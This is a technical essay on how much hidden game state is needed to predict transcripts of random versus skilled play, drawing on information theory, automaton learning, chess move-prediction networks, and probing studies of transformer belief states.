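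Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world whose state consists of the agent's coordinates, X and Y, and a colour and a counter that each have d possible values. Their method looks for variables that it can drop under a given rule. It keeps X, Y and the colour when the rule preserves the values of all actions under optimal play, X and Y when the rule preserves the best action and its value, and X alone when the rule preserves only the best action. The number of states grows with d² with all four variables and with d when the colour remains, but doesn't depend on d in the other two cases. However, planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

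If a perfect player has exactly one best move in every position, knowing that move is also enough to predict what the player does next. Predicting skilled play can therefore take very little state. The player who always fills the left column first chooses L after the histories "empty" and L, and R after LL and LLR, so sorting the histories into two groups is enough to predict every move.

But a predictor that stored only the current group couldn't update it. After another L, the player's next move is L if the left column was empty before that move, and R if it already held a disc. A predictor that reads the game move by move therefore has to count discs, which brings the number of predictive states back to five, including the finished game.

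Predicting even one move requires finer distinctions between states when the player favours better moves but doesn't always choose the best. If the probability of each move depends on the moves' values, a summary of the state must preserve more than the best action. Preserving the values of all actions under optimal play would be enough.

Random legal play is at the other end of the table. If the reward only records whether a move was legal, the first rule merges exactly those states with the same legal continuations, which is how the minimal automaton is defined. If the reward depends on winning, preserving it may require facts that don't affect legality, such as the colours in cumulative Connect-4.

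### Approximate prediction

Exact prediction can thus take fewer states than the game has only when the player rules out some legal moves completely. For all other players, the usual claim that skilled play needs less state can hold only for approximate prediction. The approximate claim is still useful because exact equality is a very strict standard. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that merging only identical situations saves nothing when no two are exactly alike, and they study merging similar situations instead. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, argue that learning exact representations can't scale to complex systems.

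Approximation helps with skilled games if the player rarely departs from a few familiar lines. In the earlier example, where the player chooses L with probability 0.95, the left column is full after two moves in 90.25% of games. A predictor that uses only the number of moves can then give R a probability of about 0.91 and usually be nearly right. Under uniform legal play, the same predictor can do no better at that point than give each move a probability of one half. One of the two columns is already full in half of all games, and in those games the predictor gives half its probability to an illegal move.

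*Computational Mechanics* defines the statistical complexity of a process as the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits of history that an exact predictor must retain. After two moves of the two-column game, this is 1.5 bits for uniform legal play and 0.48 bits for the player who chooses L with probability 0.95. Both players have three possible predictive states, but the skilled player is nearly always in the same one. A policy can therefore require as many distinctions as random play, or more, while needing less memory on average.

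The advantage depends on scoring the predictor on the player's own games. A predictor that counts moves does well on those games because positions such as (0, 2) rarely arise in them. It would do badly on a test that gave every legal position equal weight.

How much state skilled play needs also depends on what the players are trying to do. On a tall cumulative Connect-4 grid, a predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 is almost perfect on random games. If skilled players are trying to line up four discs of their own colour, the same predictor will be badly wrong whenever one of them has three in a row and an open fourth square. To do better, it would have to track the colours of the discs near the top of each column, which don't matter for predicting random games.

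## How many bits of prediction the state is worth

When prediction only has to be approximate, the state's value to a predictor is how much the loss rises if the predictor uses something easier to compute instead. Information theory gives an exact formula for this increase.

### The cost of a cheaper summary

Let A be the next move, S the state and T a summary that one can compute from the state, such as the number of discs on the board. Suppose for now that the player's choice depends only on the state. The best predictor given the state has an average loss of H(A|S), which is the uncertainty about the next move that remains for someone who knows the state. The best predictor given only the summary has an average loss of H(A|T). The cost of using the summary is the difference:

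excess loss = H(A|T) − H(A|S) = I(A;S|T)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is the average number of bits that the state adds about the next move for someone who already has the summary. By definition it equals H(A|T) − H(A|S,T), where H(A|S,T) is the uncertainty left for someone who has both. Since the state determines the summary, H(A|S,T) = H(A|S).

Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence gives the same result and shows where the excess loss comes from. A predictor that has only the summary t must use P(A|t), which averages the move probabilities of all the states with that summary, weighted by how often each occurs. In a state s, this adds D(P(A|s)‖P(A|t)) bits to the expected loss, and the excess loss is the average of these additions over all states. Merging two states therefore adds little loss if the player behaves similarly in both, or if one of them rarely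 occurs.

The formula covers only the next prediction and doesn't count the work of computing the summary. It allows summaries that a predictor reading the game one move at a time couldn't update.

### Two players of the two-column game

T is the number of moves made so far in the two-column game. The table gives the average loss in bits on each move, for uniform legal play and for the player who chooses L with probability 0.95 whenever both columns are open. The totals come from unrounded figures.

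| Move | Uniform, count only | Uniform, state | 0.95 player, count only | 0.95 player, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.446 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Whole game | 4 | 2.5 | 1.08 | 0.60 |

On the first two moves, both columns are always open and each player always chooses in the same way, so knowing the state doesn't help. Under uniform legal play, half of all games then reach (1, 1), where both columns are still open and the loss on the third move is 1 bit. In the other half, one column is full and the third move is forced, so the average loss with the state is 0.5 bits. L and R are equally common on the third move overall, so a predictor that only counts moves has a loss of 1 bit. The fourth move is always forced, so a predictor with the state has zero loss, but L and R are again equally common overall,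 so the loss without the state is another 1 bit. Knowing the state therefore reduces the total loss by 1.5 bits per game.

For the 0.95 player, each of the first two moves has an entropy of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.286 bits. The game is then at (2, 0) with probability 0.9025, at (1, 1) with probability 0.095 and at (0, 2) with probability 0.0025. Only (1, 1) leaves a choice, so the third move has an average entropy of 0.095 × 0.286, or 0.027 bits, given the state. Without the state, the probability of L is 0.095 × 0.95 + 0.0025 = 0.09275, which gives an entropy of 0.446 bits. The fourth move is L with probability 0.00725, so its entropy is 0.062 bits for the move counter and zero given the state. Knowing the state therefore reduces the number of bits needed by 0.48 per game.

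Knowing the state therefore saves about a third as many bits for the skilled player as for the random one, but the saving is a larger share of the loss without the state, about 44% compared with 37.5%. The saving in bits is more relevant to training, because training lowers the loss in bits. That saving supports the usual claim that predicting random legal play demands more world state.

The two savings also have different causes. Under uniform legal play, knowing the state helps only by ruling out illegal moves. For the 0.95 player, the state (1, 1) accounts for 0.28 of the 0.42 bits saved on the third move, although fewer than a tenth of games reach it. The move counter predicts R there because R is the usual third move, but the player nearly always picks L. Both moves are legal, so this part of the saving comes from the player's preferences, not the rules.

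Suppose the predictor is given a slightly better summary of the state, consisting of the number of moves and whether the left column is full. After two moves, it still can't tell (1, 1) from (0, 2). The 0.95 player chooses L with probability 0.95 at (1, 1) and 1 at (0, 2), so the excess loss is only 0.0002 bits per game. Under uniform legal play, the probabilities are 0.5 and 1, and the excess loss is 0.19 bits per game. Almost perfect prediction therefore requires less of the state for the skilled player than for the random one.

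### An expert who reveals more than a random player

This advantage isn't a general property of skill. Suppose a game has eight equally likely positions and eight possible moves, both numbered 1 to 8. In each position, the legal moves are the one with the same number and the next three, wrapping from 8 back to 1. Position 7, for example, allows moves 7, 8, 1 and 2.

A random player makes each of the eight moves equally often overall, so a predictor that doesn't know the position has a loss of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Knowing the position narrows the choice to four legal moves and lowers the loss to 2 bits, so the position is worth 1 bit.

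An adaptable expert always plays the best move, which in each position is the move with the same number as the position. Every move is still equally common overall, so without the position the loss is 3 bits, the same as for the random player. With the position the loss is zero, so the position is worth 3 bits, three times as much as it is for the random player.

A habitual expert might instead play move 4 in positions 1 to 4 and move 8 in positions 5 to 8. All of these moves are legal. A predictor's loss is 1 bit if it doesn't know the position and zero if it does, so the position is worth 1 bit, as it is for the random player. But the predictor can gain that whole bit by knowing only which half of the list the position is in.

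The next table gives the bits saved by a predictor that knows the half, the quarter (positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) or the exact position:

| What the predictor knows | Random player | Adaptable expert | Habitual expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1 bit) | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter (2 bits) | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact position (3 bits) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Skilled play is cheap to predict only where simple summaries already predict it, as they do for the habitual expert.

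The rules limit how much knowing the position can help predict a random player. If every position allows K of M possible moves, the loss is log₂ K with the position and at most log₂ M without it, so the position is worth at most log₂(M/K) bits. For an expert, it can be worth up to log₂ M bits, because the position may fully determine the expert's move.

### Compressing predictive states

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007), in *Optimal Causal Inference*, studied this exchange of memory for prediction in stationary processes. They look for a summary R of the past that maximizes

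I(R; future) − λ I(past; R)

The first term is the information the summary gives about the future, the second is the number of bits it retains about the past, and λ is the penalty per retained bit. When λ is high, the best summary has a single state and predicts only overall frequencies. As λ falls, the best summary has more states, and Still and colleagues prove that it recovers the causal states, the minimal sufficient statistic from the previous section, as λ approaches 0.

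Between these extremes, their solution assigns histories to summary states probabilistically. The probability of assigning a history to a state falls exponentially with the divergence between the true distribution of futures after that history and the distribution that the state predicts. This divergence is the excess loss from before, extended from one move to the whole future. Histories with slightly different futures therefore share a state when the penalty on memory is high and separate as the penalty falls.

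The Golden Mean process, an example from Still and colleagues, emits 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. Otherwise each symbol is equally likely, so the process is uniform legal play of a game with one rule. The state is whether the last symbol was a 0. Since a third of the symbols are 0s, the loss per symbol is 0.918 bits without the state and 0.667 bits with it, a saving of about 0.25 bits. Still and colleagues give the same figure for all the information the past contains about the future. An exact predictor has to retain 0.92 bits to obtain those 0.25 bits.

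How well a process compresses depends on its structure. The sequence 0011 repeated forever has four causal states, which take 2 bits to store and give 2 bits of information about the next two symbols. The best two-state summary retains 1 bit and predicts 1 bit. It determines whether the next two symbols will match, but not which of the two possible pairs they will be. Removing each bit of memory therefore removes a full bit of prediction, as with the adaptable expert.

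A third process emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if those two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. When Still and colleagues use the last three symbols to predict the next two, exact prediction needs eight states and almost 3 bits of memory, but gives only 0.23 bits of information about those two symbols. A four-state summary uses a third of the memory and keeps half of the predictive information. Keeping 90% of the information takes 70% of the memory, so a predictor of this process can use much less memory than the causal states require and lose very little.

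### How predictable chess players are

For chess, a natural baseline is a predictor that knows the position and the rules but nothing about the players. Its loss is the logarithm of the number of legal moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number, which gives 4.3 bits. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that storing each move in a sample of human games as its place in the list of legal moves takes about 5.11 bits on average when every code is a whole number of bits. Rounding up adds less than one bit per move, so the baseline's average loss is between 4.11 and 5.11 bits.

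Simple chess knowledge lowers the figure. In its *Developer update*, the chess site Lichess describes ranking the legal moves by quick rules of thumb and giving shorter codes to those near the top. *Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move* refines this method and adapts it to a particular application, reaching 3.7 bits per move.

Neural networks trained on human games do much better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a network that receives the current position and both players' ratings. Its perplexity is 4.07, so its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among about four equally likely moves. That is about 2.0 bits per move, less than half of the baseline. (The paper's introduction calls the perplexity itself "bits".) Because a network's loss includes its own errors, 2.0 bits is an upper limit on how unpredictable these players are given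 the position and ratings.

The loss without the position is harder to measure, because the full list of moves determines the position, and a network denied the board could reconstruct it. The best network in Monroe and colleagues' comparison, their own Maia-3, receives the current board and the seven before it and predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly. Allie, an earlier network that receives the moves instead of the board, predicts 55.7%, and Maia-2 predicts 52.0%. Allie's accuracy is little evidence of the position's value, since Allie may have reconstructed the position, and Monroe and colleagues mention evidence that networks of this kind do so.

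To lack the position, a predictor must be given only part of the game. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, used frequency tables that predict a move from the previous four. They describe the accuracy as relatively low, and lowest about 50 half-moves into the game (a half-move is one player's turn). Openings repeat so often that four moves can identify a familiar line, but in the middle of the game the same four moves can occur in very different positions.

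Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, provide indirect evidence of what the position is worth. They trained networks on move lists alone and measured a perplexity per move of 23.6 after training on 15,000 games and 7.7 after training on 200,000, or about 4.6 and 2.9 bits. They then trained other networks with the type of the moving piece added to some of the moves, and tested them without these labels. Training with the labels lowered the loss by about 0.57 bits with the small training set and by 0.06 bits with the large one. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the gains to better tracking of the pieces, which fits the fact that the labels hardly helped once there were enough games to learn from. But the labels may also have helped in other ways, so we can't take 0.57 bits as the value of the position.

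Subtracting Maia-2's 2.0 bits from any of these losses does not give that value either, because the networks differ in their training data and test games. A clean measurement would require training the same network twice on the same games, once with the position and once with a fixed summary of it.

For human players the position isn't a sufficient statistic either. If h is the full history, the total cost of using the summary has two parts:

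H(A|T) − H(A|h) = I(A;S|T) + I(A;h|S)

The second part is how much the history adds when the position is already known. Tang and colleagues assumed it was small. Monroe and colleagues tested this with a smaller version of Maia-3, which reached 54.0% accuracy with the current board alone and 55.4% when given either seven or 31 earlier boards as well. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) reports a larger effect. A version given only the position scored 47.61%. Adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding clock information brought it to 55.23%. The position-only version seems weak compared with Maia-2, which also receives only the current board, although the test games differ. Part of the gain may therefore have made up for information that the network did not extract from the board.

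Both results count correct guesses and not bits, so neither gives the size of the second part directly.

How predictability changes with skill depends on the predictor. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining chess search with predictions of human moves, tested Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same decisions by players of different strengths:

| Rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% |
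| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| above 2800 | 48.5% | 58.0% |

Maia-3's lead is 3.4 points for the weakest group and more than 9 for the two strongest. Monroe and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their own tests by separating the players' randomness from the predictor's shortcomings. Weak players choose inconsistently, so even an excellent predictor soon reaches a limit. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves depend on features of the position that are harder to compute. On this account, strong players are more like the adaptable expert than the habitual one, and a predictor can gain more from analyzing the board in detail when the players are good.

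## What transcripts can reveal about the hidden state

So far we have assumed that the predictor has the correct probabilities and asked how much of the state it needs to produce them. A learner has only a sample of games. Even unlimited games would not determine some facts about the state, and learning others would take more games than anyone could generate.

### Identifiable up to renaming

A feature of the world is identifiable if it is the same, apart from names, in any two worlds that produce the same distribution of data. Othello shows why names are an exception. If the colours were exchanged throughout, so that White moved first, the distribution of transcripts would be the same, because transcripts list only squares. Mirroring the board and its labels together would not change it either. So no number of transcripts can show which colour moved first or which edge of the board is on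 the left. Researchers who read a board out of a network supply those names themselves.

A learner can recover which histories lead to the same state and where each move leads from each state. In the two-column game, it can learn that LR and RL lead to the same state, and that another L leads from there to a state where only R is legal. Its labels for these two states are arbitrary and could be (1, 1) and (2, 1), or 5 and 7.

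If the policy gives every legal move a positive probability, transcripts can identify the structure of the hidden state. The games that can occur are then exactly the legal ones, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem this set of games has only one minimal automaton, up to the names of its states. Random play cannot reveal distinctions that never affect which continuations are legal, such as the disc colours in cumulative Connect-4, though skilled play may reveal them.

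If skilled players give every legal move some chance of being played, unlimited transcripts of their games reveal the rules as fully as random games do, and can reveal more about the board. Random games can reveal the rules better only if the skilled players never play some legal moves or the sample is limited.

### Rules that fit the same games

The player who always fills the left column first shows what happens when a policy rules moves out. Every transcript is LLRR, and many different rule sets allow that game:

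| Rules | Complete legal games | Legal moves after RR |
|---|---|---|
| Each column holds two discs | 6 | L |
| Any four moves | 16 | L, R |
| No L after an R | 5 | R |
| Only LLRR | 1 | RR is itself illegal |

There are 16 possible sequences of four moves, and any set of them that includes LLRR could be the set of legal games. So 2¹⁵, or 32,768, rule sets fit these transcripts equally well. A learner might prefer the simplest, but that preference comes from the learner, not from the transcripts. If a network trained on LLRR predicts L after RR, it does so because of its architecture and training procedure.

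This is a problem of coverage, the range of states that appear in the training transcripts. More games by the same player don't help.

### Legal moves that nobody plays

Skilled transcripts have a second gap, in positions that do occur. If good players avoid a legal move there, its absence looks much like the absence of an illegal move. The more rarely they play it, the harder it is to tell the two apart. If they play it with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent visits to the position is (1 − p)ⁿ.

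The table compares a move that a random player picks as one of 30 legal moves with a blunder that a skilled player makes once in 10,000 visits:

| | One of 30 equally likely moves | Move with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is still unseen after 1,000 visits | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.90 |
| Visits needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | 89 | about 30,000 |
| Chance it is legal if still unseen after 1,000 visits | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.475 |
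| Extra loss from giving it probability 10⁻⁶ | 0.45 bits | 0.0005 bits |

The third row assumes that the move was equally likely to be legal or illegal beforehand, and that the learner knows how often the player would choose it if it were legal. After 1,000 random choices without the move, the learner can be practically certain that it is illegal, whereas after 1,000 skilled choices without it, the learner knows hardly more than at the start. The last row shows the effect on training pressure. Treating the legal move as nearly impossible adds about 870 times as much loss per visit when the player is random as when the player is skilled.

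Chess and Othello positions rarely repeat after the opening, so a learner won't realistically see one of them 1,000 times and has to pool evidence from similar positions. Because of this pooling, the calculation is often too pessimistic. A queen move that loses in one position may win in another, so a learner can work out how queens move from enough games.

But pooling can also produce a false rule. In chess, a king may not move to a square that an enemy piece attacks. A queen may, but good players seldom put it where a pawn can take it for nothing. A learner that sees only their games could easily conclude that the same prohibition covers both pieces, with a few exceptions for the queen. Random games show the difference, because queens often move to attacked squares and kings never do.

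Training on a list of all the legal moves, as Balogh and Jelasity do with some of their networks, removes this ambiguity in the positions that occur in training but adds no information about other positions.

### Learning from legal examples alone

Mark Gold studied the general problem in 1967. In his model, an adversary chooses a language from a known list and presents its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each string and succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every regular language (a language that some finite automaton accepts).

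Legal examples can never refute a guess that is too broad. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that a learner trying candidate languages in order gets stuck if it reaches one that strictly contains the true language.

Balogh and Jelasity cite Gold's theorem as a reason to test only whether a network's moves are legal, and not whether it allows every legal move. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to their data, because they cap games at 150 moves, which makes the number of possible games and rule sets finite. A learner in Gold's model could then succeed by always guessing that the legal games are the ones it has seen so far. This strategy is impractical for chess, because the guess would be wrong until the learner had seen every legal game.

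Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that even with only two candidate languages, no fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can identify the right one. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length. An adversary can present even-length strings for as long as it likes before showing an odd one. But if the examples are drawn at random, and half of all draws from the larger language have odd length, the probability of 20 even-length strings in a row is about one in a million. The learner can then treat a missing string as evidence, which it can't do when someone is choosing the examples. A skilled player who avoids bad moves is more like the adversary than like a random sampler, although the player isn't trying to mislead anyone.

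Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem concerns an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce new strings in the language and no longer has to name it. They prove this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages, including lists for which Gold's task is impossible. Their algorithm keeps narrowing its guess as examples arrive and may end up drawing from an increasingly thin part of the true language. They call this a tension between validity and breadth.

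A program that generates only legal games may not have identified the rules. Next-token training demands more than legal output, because a network that gives no probability to some legal games incurs a large loss whenever one of them appears. How many legal games the network must cover depends on the sample. If every game in it is LLRR, a network that generates only LLRR has the lowest possible loss.

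### Watching a random walk

Even if the structure is identifiable, a learner may not be able to recover it in a reasonable time. Finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of accepted and rejected strings is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that even predicting an unknown automaton's output from random examples can be as hard as breaking codes based on factoring.

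These results concern worst-case automata. *Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1996) gives an efficient method for typical ones. In its model, an automaton has n states, each marked + or −, and a random bit chooses between two transitions at every step. The learner sees the bits and signs but not the states, and must predict the next sign. An adversary may choose the transitions, but a coin flip sets each state's sign.

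The random signs make states easy to tell apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, any two states that differ at all give different signs after some common input of at most 2 log₂(n²/δ) steps. For 1,000 states and δ = 0.01, that is about 53 steps, whereas telling two states apart can take hundreds of steps in the worst case. The learner records the signs that follow every input up to this length and uses the record as the state's signature. It merges states whose signatures match, so states are identified by their futures, as in the minimal automaton.

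In the simpler version, the learner may decline to predict, which returns the automaton to its starting state. The learner never predicts wrongly, and it declines at most about n⁵/δ² times on average, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. In a harder version without resets, the number of errors is still polynomial in n if δ shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n.

The bits don't have to be fair, which makes the result directly relevant to skilled play. Freund and colleagues let an adversary set the bias of each bit, as long as both values keep a fixed minimum probability. The method still works, but the bound on its errors grows. With a minimum of 0.05, which is how often the player who chooses L with probability 0.95 makes the rarer move, the power of n in the bound rises from 5 to about 18. This is an upper limit for the method and doesn't predict how a neural network would do. It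 is consistent with the rare-move calculation, which showed that full support isn't enough when some choices are very rare.

Unlike this model, game transcripts contain only moves and no signs. Freund and colleagues also consider automata that generate strings, in which the state sets the probability of the next bit and the bit determines the next state. The learner estimates these probabilities by counting. The guarantee requires that any two different states have at least an even chance of differing by a fixed margin in these probabilities.

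Some such condition is necessary. Gavaldà, Keller and colleagues, in *PAC-Learning of HMM*, summarize later work showing that automata of this kind cannot be learned efficiently in general. Efficient learning becomes possible if the states are sufficiently distinguishable and the automaton has no cycles, or if the expected string length is bounded. Othello has no cycles, since every move adds a disc. But board games can have many states with very similar futures, such as the tall Connect-4 boards that take 996 moves to tell apart, so these guarantees may be weak for them even under random play.

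### Varied inputs

Engineers have a similar condition for working out a machine's equations from records of its inputs and outputs, a task they call system identification. The input must be persistently exciting, which means varied enough to separate the effects of all the unknown parameters. Suppose the output is

yₜ = a uₜ + b uₜ₋₁

where uₜ is the input at time t. If the input is always 1, the output is always a + b, and the record fixes only the sum. If the input switches randomly between 1 and −1, the record fixes both numbers. The formal test is whether the matrix of average products of the current and previous inputs is invertible. All four entries are 1 for the constant input, so the matrix isn't invertible. For the random input it is the identity matrix.

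Good control can hide how a system works, just as good play hides the rules of a game. Suppose the state follows xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ and a controller always chooses uₜ = −k xₜ. The recorded states then follow xₜ₊₁ = (a − bk) xₜ. Even someone who knows k can't determine a and b separately, because the input never varies independently of the state. Small random changes to the input would make this possible, in the same way that occasional random moves would show that a player's habits aren't rules.

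The analogy does not extend to generalization. In a linear system, the same few numbers govern every state, so a varied input in one region is enough to work out the response everywhere. A game's rules can differ arbitrarily from one position to the next, so varied play in some positions doesn't show what is legal in others unless the learner assumes some regularity. An engineer can also try any input and record the response, whereas transcripts contain only legal moves, so a learner can infer that a move is illegal only from its absence.

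### Positions that random play misses

Uniform legal play gives every legal game a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) uses the extreme case, an automaton called the combination lock, to explain why exact learning can take exponential time. Only one sequence of moves, whose length equals the number of states, reaches the lock's special state. Every other sequence produces only zeros. With 40 binary moves, a random attempt succeeds about once in 10¹² tries. Someone who knows the combination reaches the special state every time, so a single transcript of their play shows a state that random play would almost certainly miss.

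Ron and Rubinfeld measure this difficulty by the cover time, the number of random steps that gives at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever the walk starts. They prove that a learner that chooses its own moves can learn an automaton exactly in time polynomial in the cover time. The cover time is polynomial when every state has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing transitions, for example on a map where all streets run both ways.

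Each board game starts afresh, so how often a position appears in random transcripts depends on how likely a random game is to reach it. If each player had 20 legal moves at every turn, random play would reproduce a given line of ten half-moves about once in 10¹³ games. Other move orders may lead to the same position, but well-organized positions from the middle of a chess game will still be very rare. Random transcripts therefore have gaps too. They show nearly all the legal moves in the positions they reach often, but they hardly ever include some positions that appear in skilled transcripts.

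### Agents that can pursue many goals

Broadly skilled play may reveal rules that narrowly skilled play hides. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently general agent can recover an approximate world model from its choices alone. This model consists of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that an action a in state s leads to state s′.

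Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state and receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in each recovered probability P is then at most

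√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 when n = 51 and 0.011 when n = 5,001. If the environment is deterministic, P is always 0 or 1, so the bound is zero.

The proof uses either-or goals to find the chance that an action leads to s′. An observer has the agent choose between two opening moves and then try the action 20 times. With the first move, the agent succeeds if s′ follows at most k times, and with the second, it succeeds if s′ follows more than k times. If the true chance is 0.35, s′ follows at most 6 times with probability 0.42 and at most 7 times with probability 0.60. A perfect agent therefore changes its opening move between k = 6 and k = 7, and the observer can estimate from this that the chance is roughly a third.

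A player with one narrow goal can't answer questions like these. If the goal is to complete the game LLRR, the same play is perfect under all 32,768 rule sets that allow LLRR, so we can't tell from perfect play which rule set is true. Looking ahead also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals concern only the result of its next action reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal for all those goals.

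The theorem is about querying an agent, which isn't possible with only a fixed set of transcripts. But varied goals would also make transcripts more informative. If each player of the two-column game aimed for one of the six complete games and all six goals were common, the transcripts would soon show every legal game, even though no player moved at random. Skilled play at a single game hides the rules because its goals are usually narrow.

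Richens and colleagues also note that choosing actions uniformly at random requires no world model. Random behaviour can still be good training data. They trained agents on random trajectories through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then recovered the environment's transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. This was true even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

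Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers environments in which the agent doesn't see the state, even if every state looks the same. The result still holds there because the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent has to know how those states behave in order to choose well, even though it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. The same applies to a network that predicts transcripts, because its loss depends only on the moves.

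## Experiments on small processes with known sufficient statistics

An exact predictor that keeps only a summary of the moves needs a different summary for each predictive state. A transformer can reread all the moves, so it may not need to represent a distinction until the next prediction depends on it. To test whether trained networks represent such distinctions before they need to, researchers use small random processes whose sufficient statistics they can calculate exactly.

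### Rereading the history

A transformer builds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each position in the sequence and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, then a feedforward step transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the current position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

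*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that this final vector doesn't have to distinguish predictive states. Its example has two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. C always comes second, so a network can predict it perfectly even if its final vector is the same after A as after B. Once C has appeared, the network attends to the first token and predicts A or B correctly. Its loss is 1 bit on the first token and zero afterwards, which is the best possible. In the two-column game under uniform legal play, both columns are still open after either L or R. A transformer could likewise have the same final vector after both moves and count the discs one move later.

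A recurrent network can't recover a distinction that it has dropped, because it carries a single vector of fixed size from one token to the next and has no further access to the earlier tokens.

Training a transformer to predict several future tokens doesn't rule out such shortcuts if the transformer predicts each token separately. Hu and colleagues show this with four equally likely sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. Whether the first letter is D or S, A and B are equally likely in second place and equally likely in third place. D and S determine only whether those two letters match, so a network can predict each place as well as possible from the first letter without distinguishing D from S.

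Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training therefore does not inherently favor transformers that compress the history into a state. They add a second task, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the final vector at the next position from the current final vector and the next token. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly at both tasks, the final vector is a sufficient statistic for the whole future. One could then generate the rest of the sequence from that vector alone, by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the vector.

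Ordinary training can still favor computing things before they are needed, because later positions can use the results of earlier ones. Training adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the losses at all later positions as well as its own. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use the term "pre-caching" for computing something that doesn't help at the current position but may help later. They tested for it with a two-layer transformer that reads a list of random numbers. At most positions it must return the current number, but with probability p it must instead return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it helps to compute each sine when its number arrives.

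The network learned to pre-cache the sines even with p = 0.01, when there is a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Its scaled error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a network whose training ignored the effect of each computation on later losses, and 1.26 for always answering zero. But Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2, where the features that helped with the next token were mostly the ones that also helped later. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

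### Belief states inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues introduced a way to look for these distinctions inside a network. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with three to five hidden states, and calculated the correct belief state after every possible sequence of up to ten tokens. They used linear regression to predict these belief states from the network's activations. A regression or small classifier used this way is called a probe.

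Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. It stays in the same state on 90% of steps, and each state has a different most likely letter, which it emits about 77% of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can never be certain of the state, and the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recovered this fractal from the activations after the last layer. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the regression placed every sequence near the centre of the triangle.

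The fractal doesn't settle the question about unneeded distinctions. In Mess3, the belief state and the next-token distribution are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can show which of the two a network represents, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out.

The second process can separate the two. It is the three-bit process from the discussion of compression, in which the third bit shows whether the two random bits before it differ. Suppose a predictor knows that the first random bit has just appeared. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the prediction for the third bit depends on both random bits. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token distribution.

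Here the regression failed on each layer separately, including the last, but worked when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token distributions explained only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token.

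The regression's failure on the last layer fits the rereading argument. Later positions never read that layer's output, so training doesn't reward keeping information there that the next prediction doesn't use. The regression's success on the combined layers may partly reflect that it had several times as many inputs.

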